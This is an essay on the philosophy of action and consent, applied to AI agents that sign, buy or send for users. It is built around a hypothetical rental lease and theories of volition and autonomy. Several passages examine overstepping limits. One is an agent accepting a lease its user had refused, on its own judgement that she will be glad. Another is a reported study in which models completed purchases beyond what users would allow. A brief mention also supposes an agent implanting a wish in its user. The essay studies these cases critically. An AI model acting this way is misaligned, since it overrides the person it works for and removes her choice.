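# Can an AI Legitimately Act for People Who Have Not Chosen? Volition, Consent and Acting on Another's Behalf

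## Two questions about acting for someone else

People often act on behalf of others. Solicitors sign for their clients, adult children pay the bills of ailing parents, and surgeons operate on people who arrive at hospital unconscious. The person being acted for is the principal, and anyone who acts with her authority is her proxy. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when a proxy's act counts as the principal's own, and when anybody may act for a person who has not authorised it. Both questions now arise for AI agents too, which are AI systems that take actions, such as sending, buying or signing, rather than only giving answers. An AI agent can act for a person on her instruction or on a prediction of what she would want.

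### Maya's flat

Maya is looking for a flat to rent, and a landlord has offered her one. She has to sign the lease by midnight, and another applicant is waiting. Maya is on a long flight with her phone off. Her AI agent has access to her email and can sign documents through her account, and at eleven o'clock it accepts the lease. The five versions of this story differ only in what passed between Maya and the agent beforehand.

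1. The order: before boarding, Maya told the agent to accept this flat.
2. The mandate: she told it to secure any flat that met her terms (a maximum rent, two rooms, half an hour from work at most), and this flat meets them.
3. The prediction: she told it nothing. It predicts that she would accept, and the prediction is correct.
4. The override: she had seen the offer and said no. The agent judges that she will be glad of the flat once she lives there, and accepts it.
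5. The unread approval: Maya was reachable after all. The agent sent her the lease with an "approve" button, and she pressed it without reading.

The landlord receives the same signed lease each time and could not tell from it which version had taken place.

The story goes a little beyond what products on sale can do. Meta's personal agent Muse, released in the United States in September 2026, can send emails, sell a car and book travel for its user, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*. It asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, though Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* adds that it does "low-risk" tasks without sign-off. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that OpenAI's rival agents, the dots, schedule meetings and arrange travel. Since November, a small group of American subscribers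 has also been able to shop through them. According to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases in advance, within set spending limits, product categories and time periods, which would move its customers from something like Maya's order to something like her mandate.

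Automation is patchier in housing. The rental-search company brightplace (2026) claims that an agent can use its service to run a renter's whole search, up to booking a tour, but its announcement describes no later steps. In The San Francisco Focal's *San Francisco Renters Deploy AI Agents in a Desperate Apartment Hunt* (2026), a property manager suspects that an agent filed a rental application with his firm two minutes after a listing appeared, but he infers this from the speed alone.

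### Attribution and permissibility

The example raises two questions. The question of attribution is whether the acceptance is Maya's own exercise of will, so that it is true that she took the flat. The question of permissibility is whether the agent may accept the flat for her, even if the acceptance is not her own act.

The two questions are easy to confuse because in the most common cases one fact seems to answer both. When a woman asks a friend to collect a parcel for her, her request makes it right for the friend to take it, and it is also why we say that she had the parcel collected. Without the request, both claims look doubtful.

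A hospital case shows that the two questions are different. A cyclist arrives unconscious and bleeding internally, and the surgeon operates. Nearly everyone agrees that the surgeon may do so, but nobody would say that the cyclist decided to have the operation. It must therefore be permissible for some reason other than his choice, presumably because he cannot decide, waiting might kill him, and nobody knows of any refusal.

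A choice can also be a person's own and still be a bad one. If a man sees a guitar in a shop window and, on a whim, spends a month's wages on it though he cannot play, the purchase may well be a bad one. It is still his own in every ordinary sense, and his folly is no reason to attribute it to anyone else.

The guitar example shows that a choice can be one's own without being good, but not that a proxy may not carry it out. In a second example, a woman tells her brother which candidate she supports. He goes to the polling station, gives her name and votes for that candidate, although she has never completed the formalities that proxy voting requires. The choice of candidate is hers, but he was not entitled to cast her ballot. Anthropic's personal agent, Claude Duet, is subject to a similar restriction. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*,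 Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even with the user's approval. A transfer that the user had read, understood and approved would be as much her decision as any she makes at a bank counter, but Duet still may not carry it out. Anthropic may have adopted this product policy for reasons that have little to do with ethics, such as fraud or liability, but it is a working example of a system in which the user's will does not settle what the agent may do.

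The two answers affect which complaints Maya can fairly make. If the flat turns out to be damp and the acceptance was her own, "you chose it" is a fair reply to her complaint about the damp. If the agent had no right to accept, she can complain that somebody decided for her at all, even if the flat is dry and sunny. The agent may have had the right to accept even if the acceptance was not Maya's own act, so showing that it was not hers does not show that the agent wronged her.

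Attribution also involves more than identifying who physically acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* uses the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. She turns on the light intentionally but does not intentionally alert the burglar, though alerting him is still something she does. On one view, this is because alerting the burglar is the same event as turning on the light. On another, it is because the intentional act of turning on the light generates the act of alerting him. On either view, a person's acts can include things she did not intend.

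It is harder to say how far they reach through an intermediary. Unlike a light switch, an agent with a mandate to find a flat selects among options, and it may find one on a street Maya has never heard of.

The unread approval raises the opposite problem, because Maya gave it herself. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people interact with language models, cautions that having the final choice over whether to use an AI system's output does not by itself establish control over the action that follows. A fingerprint scan would not help much, because it is good evidence of who approved a lease but not that she knew what was in it.

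### Will, autonomy and legitimacy

A person's will is her power to decide what to do and to set herself to do it. An exercise of that power is an act of will, traditionally called a volition. Wanting to do something is less than willing it, since a person can spend an hour wanting to get out of bed before doing anything about it.

Autonomy is governing one's own life. The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two parts of it, sovereignty (having the last say on a matter) and non-alienation (living in accordance with one's own deep commitments). Autonomy is distinct from free will, though the two are often confused. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli treats free will as mainly a metaphysical question about whether prior causes determine what we do, and autonomy as a normative idea about acting on reasons that one can call one's own. We can therefore consider Maya's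 case without first solving the problem of determinism. Nor does autonomy require freedom from all outside influence, which Cavalli, following the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, regards as a fantasy. Even if a friend's enthusiasm first drew Maya to the neighbourhood, her decision to live there can still be her own.

Engineers also use "autonomy" for a property of machines. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The scale is useful for design, but it does not measure authority. Once Maya's plane has taken off, the agent works without her under the order, the mandate, the prediction and the override, though these cases are very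 different. Feng and colleagues also define a user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. In the prediction version Maya has made no request about flats, so it is unclear whether she is the user of this service.

The word "agent" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. In philosophy, an agent is any being with the capacity to act, while in law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal. Calling a piece of software Maya's agent does not give it the authority it would need to be her proxy.

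An agent acts legitimately on another's behalf when he has the right to do what he does, so that the principal cannot complain merely because someone else decided. Legitimacy does not depend on the quality of the result. A stranger who lets himself into a house and repairs the boiler has no right to be there, even if his work is excellent. The most familiar source of legitimacy is consent, which makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Whether the landlord can hold Maya to the lease is a separate legal question, because the law may bind her to an agreement that her agent had no right to make.

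Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. It depends on the decision, so someone with dementia may have the capacity to choose her lunch but not to sell her house. The cyclist has none while he is unconscious. Maya has capacity throughout her flight, even though she cannot use her phone. Much of the usual defence of the surgeon rests on the patient's incapacity, so anyone extending that defence to Maya's agent has to say what replaces incapacity as the justification.

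### What was good for her, what she wanted and what she chose

People who defend an act done for someone else tend to say that it was good for her, that she wanted it, or that she chose it. These claims sound alike but need different evidence. Whether the flat is good for Maya depends on things like the rent, the damp and the journey to work, and a surveyor who had never met her could settle a fair part of it. Whether she wanted it depends on her attitudes, and her saved searches and messages are some evidence of those. Whether she chose it depends on whether she did something, at a particular time, that settled the matter.

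Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Maya might choose a flat that she does not much like and that is bad for her because she is tired of looking. She might also want three flats when she can rent only one. Even complete information about her wants might not reveal which she would take, and there may be no fact about which she would take until she chooses.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), a paper on shopping agents, draws a related distinction. It defines φ(p, u) as how well a product p fits a user u, on a scale from 0 to 1, and π(p, e, u) as the furthest action the agent may appropriately take without asking, which also depends on the evidence e about the purchase. A high φ does not imply a high π. In the paper's example, an agent finds a discounted pair of shoes with a wide toe for a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow ones.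 The shoes suit her very well, but whether the agent may buy them without asking still depends on other things, such as whether she could return them and how the price compares with what she normally pays.

To test this, the researchers asked fifteen people to imagine themselves as the shopper and mark the furthest step they would allow without confirmation. They then gave such purchases to sixteen language models and told them that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want unnecessary interruptions. Models went further than the participants would have allowed, and some bought even when their own output noted that relevant product information was missing. However, the participants were only imagining the situation, and the exercise assumed that the user had delegated the purchase. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the limits of a mandate, as in Maya's second version,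 than about what an agent may do when nobody has delegated anything.

A survey of 25,590 people, which Shimizu and colleagues cite, suggests that the public draws a similar line. Of those asked, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase by itself. People may care about choosing as well as about getting what they want, or they may expect the agent to guess wrong. The figures fit both explanations equally well. The prediction version of Maya's story rules out the second by stipulating that the agent is right, so if something still seems wrong when it signs, the reason cannot be that it misjudged her.

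In that version, the agent can truthfully claim that Maya would have chosen the flat, which is more than claiming that she wanted it. This falls somewhere between wanting and choosing, because it describes a choice she has not made. A poll that predicts an election result exactly does not elect anybody. But an election follows the poll, whereas Maya's deadline will pass before anyone can ask her. Whether a correct forecast can stand in for the choice in such circumstances is disputed.

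Forecasting whether Maya would give permission, rather than whether she would take the flat, does not obviously help. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) proposes a model that learns from data which actions a given user would authorise, because one person may allow purchases within a budget while another insists on approving every transaction. This is plainly better than one rule for everybody. But a forecast that Maya would give permission is still a claim about what she would do, and she has not yet done it.

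In the override version, the agent relies instead on its expectation that Maya will be glad. Her gladness next spring would be some evidence that the flat was good for her, and that she had by then come to want it. It would be poor evidence that she had chosen it, and so would her own sincere account of her reasons. Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the face they found most attractive and the experimenters handed them a different one. Most did not notice the switch, and explained a choice they had never made. Picking a face matters little, and Maya would surely remember having turned down a lease, but the experiment does show that a person can feel that she made a choice, and give reasons for it, when she did not make it.

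## What an act of will is

The people in the Lund experiment explained a choice they had never made, so a sense of having chosen does not prove that one did. To find out what would, philosophers usually start with something much simpler than renting a flat. Ludwig Wittgenstein started with raising an arm, and asked what remains if we subtract the arm's going up from my raising it. Something must remain, because an arm can go up without anyone raising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm rises because somebody is tickling him. We can ask a similar question about the lease. Maya's name is on it, but what else must be true for her to have taken the flat?

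### Volitions and trying

An old answer, called volitionism, is that the extra ingredient is a volition, which starts the movement. Prichard, in *Moral Obligation* (1949), went further than most volitionists and argued that acting simply is willing. He thought that moving my hand cannot consist in causing it to move, because causing something is not itself an activity, though it may require one. The activity it requires, he argued, is willing, which everyone recognises but no one can define. Willing usually has effects, and we describe acts of will by them, as in "moving a finger" or "giving a friend a headache". On this view, a woman who wills her hand to move, unaware that it is too numb from cold to do so, has done the same sort of thing as a woman whose hand moves.

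Prichard saw no reason to think we can will only movements of our own bodies. We can will a table to slide across the floor, and a football supporter can will a player to run faster. If the player then speeds up, the supporter has got what he willed. But he has not made the player run faster unless his willing affected the player, which it presumably did not.

Carl Ginet, an American philosopher, gives volition a much smaller range. In *Volition*, Ginet (2005) holds that a person can will only the exertion of her own body at the present moment. She wills, roughly, that this very act of willing should make a certain part of her body push with a certain force in a certain direction. A swimmer can decide all at once to do another length, but she can will the strokes only as she swims them. Ginet compares willing to steering a car with a wheel rather than pressing buttons that set off preset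 manoeuvres. The swimmer's intention contains the plan, and her volitions carry it out from moment to moment.

Ginet also separates volition from desire. Suppose a man is sure that his arm is paralysed and tries to move it just to learn what failing feels like. He wills the movement without wanting or intending it. Hugh McCann, whose theory is otherwise close to Ginet's, holds that anyone who wills to exert himself also intends to. According to Duncan's review of *The Works of Agency* (2002), McCann argues from the reports of paralysed people that they perform the basic act of willing but nothing follows from it.

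Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby rebuilt the theory around the everyday notion of trying. Cleveland, in *Act descriptions basic actions trying*, calls this revival "new-wave volitionism". They argue that an onlooker who wrongly suspects my arm is paralysed, and then sees me raise it, can truly say that I tried to raise it and succeeded. His suspicion changed nothing about what I did, so I must have been trying all along, and the same must hold for actions that nobody doubts. We seldom mention trying when success is certain, but only because of how conversation works.

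This establishes that whoever acts intentionally also tries, but not that the trying is an inner event that causes the movement. Cleveland thinks the trying is the movement. In *The Intention/Volition Debate*, Adams and Mele reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that intention, trying and feedback from the body can together fill every role that philosophers have assigned to volitions.

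The choice between these versions matters in practice when an AI agent is involved, because taking a lease through an agent is not a movement of one's own body. On Ginet's account, when Maya gives the order before boarding, she wills some movements of her thumb or tongue. That willing ends before the plane leaves and is never directed at the flat. On Hornsby's account, a person can try to open a door, not merely to push, so Maya may well have been trying to take the flat. If she told the agent nothing, then on either account nothing in her was directed at accepting it.

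### Ryle's regress

The most famous attack on volitions comes from Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) presents them as a theorist's invention, since nobody reports having performed five quick volitions before lunch. His main argument is a dilemma:

1. An act is voluntary because a volition caused it.
2. A volition is itself an act of mind, so it is either voluntary or involuntary.
3. If it is voluntary, then by the first premise an earlier volition caused it, a still earlier one caused that, and so on without end.
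4. If it is involuntary, the person cannot help willing what she wills. But if I cannot help willing to pull the trigger, it is absurd to call my pulling it voluntary.
5. So volitions cannot be what makes acts voluntary.

One reply is to reject the second premise and say that "voluntary" and "involuntary" do not apply to volitions. Ryle anticipated this reply and answered that if volitions are the wrong sort of thing to be voluntary, they are presumably also the wrong sort of thing to be virtuous or wicked, yet many moralists had invoked volitions to explain virtue and wickedness.

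Prichard's position suggests a better reply. He held that willing to will is impossible, because what we will must always be something other than willing. A man hesitating to get out of bed needs a stronger desire to get up, which he may produce by thinking of his breakfast going cold. He does not need a second act of will to cause the first. On this view, the first premise applies to bodily movements, which need a volition to be voluntary, but not to volitions themselves. The blog essay *Ryle on the will* (2016) compares this to homicide. A death is a homicide if a human being caused it, but it does not follow that the killer must also be a homicide.

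That leaves the fourth premise, which seems to confuse two meanings of "involuntary". The volitionist admits that a volition is involuntary in the sense that no earlier volition caused it. Ryle needs it to be involuntary in the sense that the person could not help it, as she cannot help a sneeze. Decisions show that these senses differ, since nobody first decides to decide to take the earlier train, yet deciding to take it is not like sneezing. The regress therefore does not refute volitionism, but it does force volitionists to admit that they have explained the activity of the body by the activity of the will and left the will's own activity unexplained. Prichard was content with that, since he thought willing indefinable.

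Ryle's other objections are harder to answer. If only a hidden volition makes an act voluntary, a judge can only guess whether the accused acted voluntarily, yet judges decide this every day without having heard of volitions. Ryle looks instead at abilities and circumstances. A boy who ties a granny knot is at fault if he had learned to tie a reef knot, usually got it right, and was not ill, panicking or under duress. Volitions are also hard to count, which the blog essay treats as a more serious problem than the regress. If I go to the kitchen for ice cream, did I perform one volition or ten? Ginet has an answer, because steering is continuous and nobody expects to count it. But Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* (1994), doubts that every action involves willing. A pianist who knows a sonata no longer needs the self-prompting she used to learn it. A woman waiting to drop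 a key down a stairwell may let go simply because she sees that it has stopped swinging above her friend's hands.

### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson left volitions out of his theory of action and began with how we explain what people do. Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a primary reason. Larry might also want a cream soda and know that the barber sells it. Both pairs make sense of the trip, but if he went for the haircut, only the first explains it. Davidson argued that the difference must be causal, meaning that the reason for which Larry went is the one that caused him to go. On the causal theory that grew out of this argument, a movement is an intentional action because the person's own mental states caused it.

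Davidson also wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies" and "the rest is up to nature", but he held that one movement can have many descriptions. In his view, a woman who flips a switch, lights the room and alerts a burglar performs a single action, which is intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of an act to include its consequences or squeeze it down to the movement of a finger.

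However, the system between Maya's instruction and the lease may have options of its own to choose from, and the accordion effect does not extend so easily through somebody else's choice. A man who talks his neighbour into buying a dog has caused a purchase but has not bought a dog. If the neighbour buys the dog for him, on his instructions and with his money, we say that the man bought it. The causal chain may be much the same in both cases, so the difference must depend partly on authority, as it does whenever one person acts through another.

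Causation also creates a problem within the theory, because mental states can cause what a person wants, but in the wrong way. Davidson himself gave the standard example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go intentionally, and perhaps did not act at all.

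In another of Davidson's examples, the deviation comes after the person has acted. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The shot caused the death he wanted, but most people would hesitate to say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Alfred Mele suggests that an intention must be the immediate cause of the movement, which would rule out causation by way of the climber's nervousness. Others require the movement to be sensitive to the person's reasons. The climber's movement fails this test, because his hands would have slackened in just the same way if he had noticed that a safety latch held the rope to his hips. Harry Frankfurt argued that the person must guide the movement while it is under way. For cases like the pigs, Mele and Paul Moser require the outcome to follow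 the person's plan, at least roughly. None of these proposals has won general acceptance. McCann claims that a volitional theory escapes the problem, but Audi points out that something might cause the volition itself in a deviant way.

### Being settled on something

Davidson's early theory explained action using only desires and beliefs, and Michael Bratman argued that these are not enough. I may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, and still not go. I lack an intention, the state of being settled on going.

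Bratman argued that intentions, unlike desires, settle questions and organise later planning for a person with limited time and many things to arrange. Suppose I can take one holiday and find Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally attractive. When I settle on Daytona Beach, I stop deliberating, though I may not think it the better place and my desires may not have changed. I then have to book a hotel there, and I can no longer plan as if I might be in Poughkeepsie that week. Merely wanting to go to Daytona Beach would not require any of this, and I can go on wanting both holidays for as long as I like without being irrational.

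A person's wants do not always determine what they will choose, so even complete information about Maya's wants might not reveal which of three flats she would take. An observer might have guessed that I would go to Daytona Beach, perhaps because I tend to pick the first name on a list, but his guess would not have decided where I went.

Some philosophers think Bratman draws too sharp a line. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that we can understand planning as one phase of an action that takes time, without a special state of intending that comes before it. Even on that view, the traveller has begun to do something, unlike the person who merely wants both holidays.

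On Bratman's account, plans are also usually incomplete when we adopt them. Someone who means to bring snacks to a motor race can decide later which snacks to bring and where to buy them. Maya's mandate fits this account well, since she has settled on taking a flat that meets her terms and left the details open. But the person bringing snacks will fill in the details himself, whereas Maya has handed hers to a system that will fill them in without her.

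### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a person's own knowledge of what she is doing makes her action intentional, and that it is a mistake to look for an extra event behind the movement, whether a volition or a desire. She described a man who is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house. Asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a further description under which his action is intentional, and together they show how he sees one thing as a means to the next. If he could only answer "I was not aware I was doing that", his action would not be intentional under the description he was asked about.

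A person acting intentionally knows what he is doing without watching himself. I have to look at the board to learn what somebody else is writing on it, but I know what I am writing without looking. If my hand produces a different word, Anscombe would say that the mistake is in the performance and not in my judgment. Likewise, a shopper whose basket does not match his list has made a mistake in his shopping, while a detective whose notes on the shopping do not match the basket has made a false record.

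Many philosophers think that Anscombe required too much knowledge for intentional action. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies but doubts that he is getting through to the tenth sheet. He does not know that he is making ten copies, but if he is, he is surely doing so intentionally. Hornsby, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (1998), makes the weaker claim that a person who acts intentionally knows at least what she is trying to do.

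Anscombe's followers have also noticed that an action can continue through a great deal of interruption. A woman can be writing a letter while she is in the kitchen making a snack, because she will return to the desk guided by her idea of what she is doing. In the same sense, Maya might be renting a flat while she is asleep over the Atlantic. If she had given the order, she could tell the passenger beside her which flat she was taking. If she had given the mandate, she could say that she was getting a flat but could not name the street. If she had given neither, she would have to be told that she was renting one, just as the passenger would.

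### The feeling of willing

All these accounts allow that willing normally feels like something. Hornsby asks us to imagine being wired up so that a finger moves whenever someone else decides it should. We would not be moving the finger, and we would also lack the usual experience of moving it. Psychologists have studied how closely the experience of acting matches whether a person is actually acting.

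The physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1983. They asked a handful of participants to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Participants reported where the dot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes such movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but participants' reports placed their awareness only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is conscious of deciding on it, though he thought the person might still have time to veto it.

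Critics have attacked nearly every step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the radical reading, on which intentions have no effect on action, is now widely thought to rest on faulty grounds. People are poor at timing their own mental events to a fraction of a second. Mele argues that the early activity may be an urge or a preparation to move, with the intention coming later. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that it may be random background activity rather than preparation. A person with no particular reason to move now rather than later may move when this activity happens to cross a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned at the moment of movement would then show a steady rise, even if the person never decided early on any single occasion.

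Libet's participants also had nothing at stake, unlike most people making choices they care about. In 2019, Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik published a test of whether this matters. Participants chose between two non-profit organisations by pressing one of two buttons. In deliberate trials, the chosen organisation could receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, both could receive $500 whichever button the participant pressed. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones. Other brain activity during deliberation might have masked the signal in the scalp recordings, so its absence is weaker evidence than its presence would be. Even so, the result makes it risky to generalise from flexing a finger to choosing a home.

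The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied the opposite error, in which people feel responsible for something they did not do. In an experiment he and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, a participant and a confederate jointly used a computer mouse to move a cursor over a screen of small pictures, stopping every so often. The participant sometimes heard the name of a picture on the screen, such as "swan", over headphones. On some trials the confederate, following secret instructions, forced the cursor to stop on that picture. Participants then rated how far they had intended the stop. They gave higher ratings when they heard the word five seconds or one second before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. In a later study by Wegner and colleagues, participants kept still in front of a mirror while another person's arms reached around from behind and moved where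 their own would have been. Participants who heard each movement announced in advance felt more control over the arms.

Wegner argued from results like these that the experience of conscious will is an inference. We feel that we did something when a fitting thought came shortly before it and we notice no other cause. He may well be right about the experience, but it does not follow that willing never causes anyone to act. In the mouse experiment, the participant was helping to move the mouse and could not easily tell who had stopped it, and average ratings stayed nearer the middle of the scale than the top. People sometimes misjudge who did something under such conditions, but this does not show that they never do anything, just as a visual illusion does not show that nobody sees.

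People can also feel that they have acted when they have not. William James quoted a physician's account of a patient who had no feeling in his arm. The physician held the arm down and asked the patient to shut his eyes and raise it. When the patient opened his eyes, he was astonished to find that the arm had not moved. Maya's impression when she lands would therefore be poor evidence about the lease. If she had spent the flight thinking about that flat and then found a message saying it was hers, she would be in much the same position as someone who hears "swan" just before the cursor stops on one.

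### The order, the mandate and the prediction

When Maya gives the order, her will is involved in many of the ways the theories describe. She performed some volitions in speaking or typing, she was settled on this flat, and she knew what she was doing. The acceptance came about as she had planned and for her reasons. The agent took the last step but had nothing important left to choose. A follower of Davidson could say that her only action was giving the instruction, which became an acceptance of the flat once the agent had carried it out, as flipping a switch becomes lighting a room only when the bulb comes on. Ginet would place the flat outside the content of her volition, but he would place the light outside it as well, and people still count as turning on lights. Maya's order would count even if she gave it under a compulsion she detests, which is one reason Frankfurt added higher-order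 volitions, wants about which of one's wants should prevail.

With the mandate, the agent does select, and the description starts to matter. Maya intentionally took a flat that met her terms, but it is doubtful that she intentionally took the one in Mill Lane, since she had never heard of it. This is not a serious problem in itself, since a man who intentionally buys a lottery ticket has usually not chosen its number. But her will reaches the particular flat only through her terms, so it matters how the agent applied them. Suppose five flats qualified and the agent took the Mill Lane one because its owner paid a commission. The flat suits Maya's terms as well as the barber's shop suited Larry's wish for a cream soda. Her terms explain why it was eligible, but not why she got it rather than one of the other four. Or suppose the agent measured the journey from the wrong office, and the flat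 it picked happens to be close to the right office too. The flat meets every term, but by a fluke, just as the gunman's enemy died by a fluke.

The prediction is the hardest case for the causal theory. The agent accepted because it had inferred from Maya's messages and saved searches that she wanted such a flat, so her desires helped cause the acceptance, which satisfied them. Audi describes a very similar case, in which my desires and beliefs set off a machine that lifts my arm just when I want to ask a question at a lecture, although I never willed the arm to rise. It rises for reasons that are in a sense mine, but I do not raise it.

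The sensitivity test, one of the usual repairs for deviant chains, does not exclude this case. It excludes the climber's, because his hands would have slackened whatever the facts about the rope. But a good prediction agent would have turned the flat down if the rent had been higher or if Maya had started looking in another city, so it may track her reasons more closely than her own tired judgment would. Christopher Peacocke noticed the general difficulty in 1979, with the example of a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions and decides to stimulate his nerves so that his body carries them out. The movements fit the patient's intentions perfectly, but they depend on somebody else's decision. A plausible repair is to require that the person guide the action herself, so that she learns how things are going and can correct them. Maya could correct nothing because her phone was off.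 She is also worse placed than Peacocke's patient, who had at least formed the intention that the neurophysiologist carried out.

Defenders of the agent might point out that Maya intentionally saved the searches that led to the lease. If the accordion effect extends that far, then by saving them she brought it about that she had a flat. But the acceptance would then only be like alerting the burglar, a consequence of something done for another purpose. It also fails Anscombe's test, because if anyone had asked Maya on the plane why she was taking the flat, she would have had to say that she was not aware she was.

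Better prediction would not help, because it would only match what Maya got more closely to what she wanted, and that match was already perfect for the football supporter, the climber and the man whose arm the machine lifted. Each theory requires something besides the match: a volition or a trying that brings the result about, reasons that cause it in the right way, an intention that it carries out, or knowledge of it that does not come from finding out afterwards. In the prediction version, Maya had wants that would have been good grounds for taking the flat, but she had not yet acted on them.

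## What makes a decision one's own

A gambler who has sworn to stop may still place a bet. By all the usual theories of action, the bet is intentional, yet he may hate the desire that moved him and want to be rid of it. The bet is his own in the sense that he made it, but in a stronger sense it seems not to be. Enoch's notion of non-alienation, which draws on Harry Frankfurt's work, is close to this stronger sense.

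The difference matters for AI because a system can leave a decision entirely to Maya and still do much to shape it. She might deliberately choose to take the flat because of a wish the system gave her.

### Siding with a desire

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a person's desire that a particular desire be the one that moves her to act. Despite its name, a second-order volition is a kind of desire and not an act of will.

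Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he felt their craving. He wants to want the drug, so he has a second-order desire. But he does not want the craving to lead him to take the drug, so he has no second-order volition in its favour.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can fairly say that he was moved by a force other than his own will. The willing addict craves the drug just as strongly but is delighted with his craving, and would try to renew it if it faded. He could not stop if he tried, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will. The third addict is a wanton, Frankfurt's term for someone who has no second-order volitions and does not care which of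 his desires moves him. Frankfurt thinks that animals and small children are wantons. *Frankfurt's Theory* extends the idea to single acts, so that an adult who normally cares about her motives can sometimes act wantonly.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are only more desires. If the unwilling addict's craving is not his own merely because he has it, it is unclear why his desire about the craving would be. Requiring a third-order desire to support the second raises the same problem again. Frankfurt had written that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one of his desires, but Watson called this "arbitrary" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*).

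Watson looked instead at what a person values. A squash player who has just lost badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent with the racket without seeing anything good in doing so. The urge motivates him, but he does not value acting on it. On Watson's account, a person acts freely when what motivates him agrees with what he values. This gives the right result for the squash player, but Watson later admitted that it is too strict. A student may throw herself into a party the night before an exam while believing that she ought to be in bed, and still not disown her wish to be at the party.

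Frankfurt conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) he tried to say what makes a commitment decisive. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures twice could keep checking, but stopping is not arbitrary if he stops because he is confident that he would get the same answer. Likewise, a person commits herself decisively to a desire when she does so without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Frankfurt later described this wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, which consists in having no active interest in changing the state of one's desires. Because satisfaction is not itself a desire, it needs no further desire to support it. Peeters accepts that these replies stop the regress but denies that they give sufficient grounds for personhood.

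A more practical worry is that people can be satisfied for bad reasons. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone may stop struggling against a desire because he is depressed or worn out. Bratman's proposal extends his account of planning to plans about how to deliberate. Maya's policy for choosing a home, for example, might be to give no weight to her wish to impress her sister. Bratman calls this a self-governing policy. If that wish then drives her to take a flat, she has not governed herself in taking it, however strong the wish was.

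On this view, self-governing policies represent a person's own standpoint because they connect her past decisions with her future actions, which passing desires do not. She must also be satisfied with the policy, which here means only that none of her other policies conflict with it. A policy can settle what her values leave open, such as how much weight to give to music and to family, just as a decision can settle which of two equally attractive holidays to take.

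### Values implanted overnight

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele described a case that is difficult for all these views. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but values other things too, and publishes less. Their dean wants another Ann. Without Beth's knowledge, he hires brainwashers who study Ann's values and implant them in Beth overnight, removing whatever would compete with them. In the morning, Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm for work. After thinking it over, she approves of it completely.

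Beth now passes every test described so far. She wants to be moved by her desire to work, and she has no reservations about it. She judges philosophy to be the best use of her time, and her policies give it priority. If these tests are sufficient, her decision to spend Sunday in the library is as much her own as Ann's. Frankfurt accepted this kind of conclusion, at least about moral responsibility. He thought that if a person stands wholeheartedly behind what she does, it does not matter how she came to be that way.

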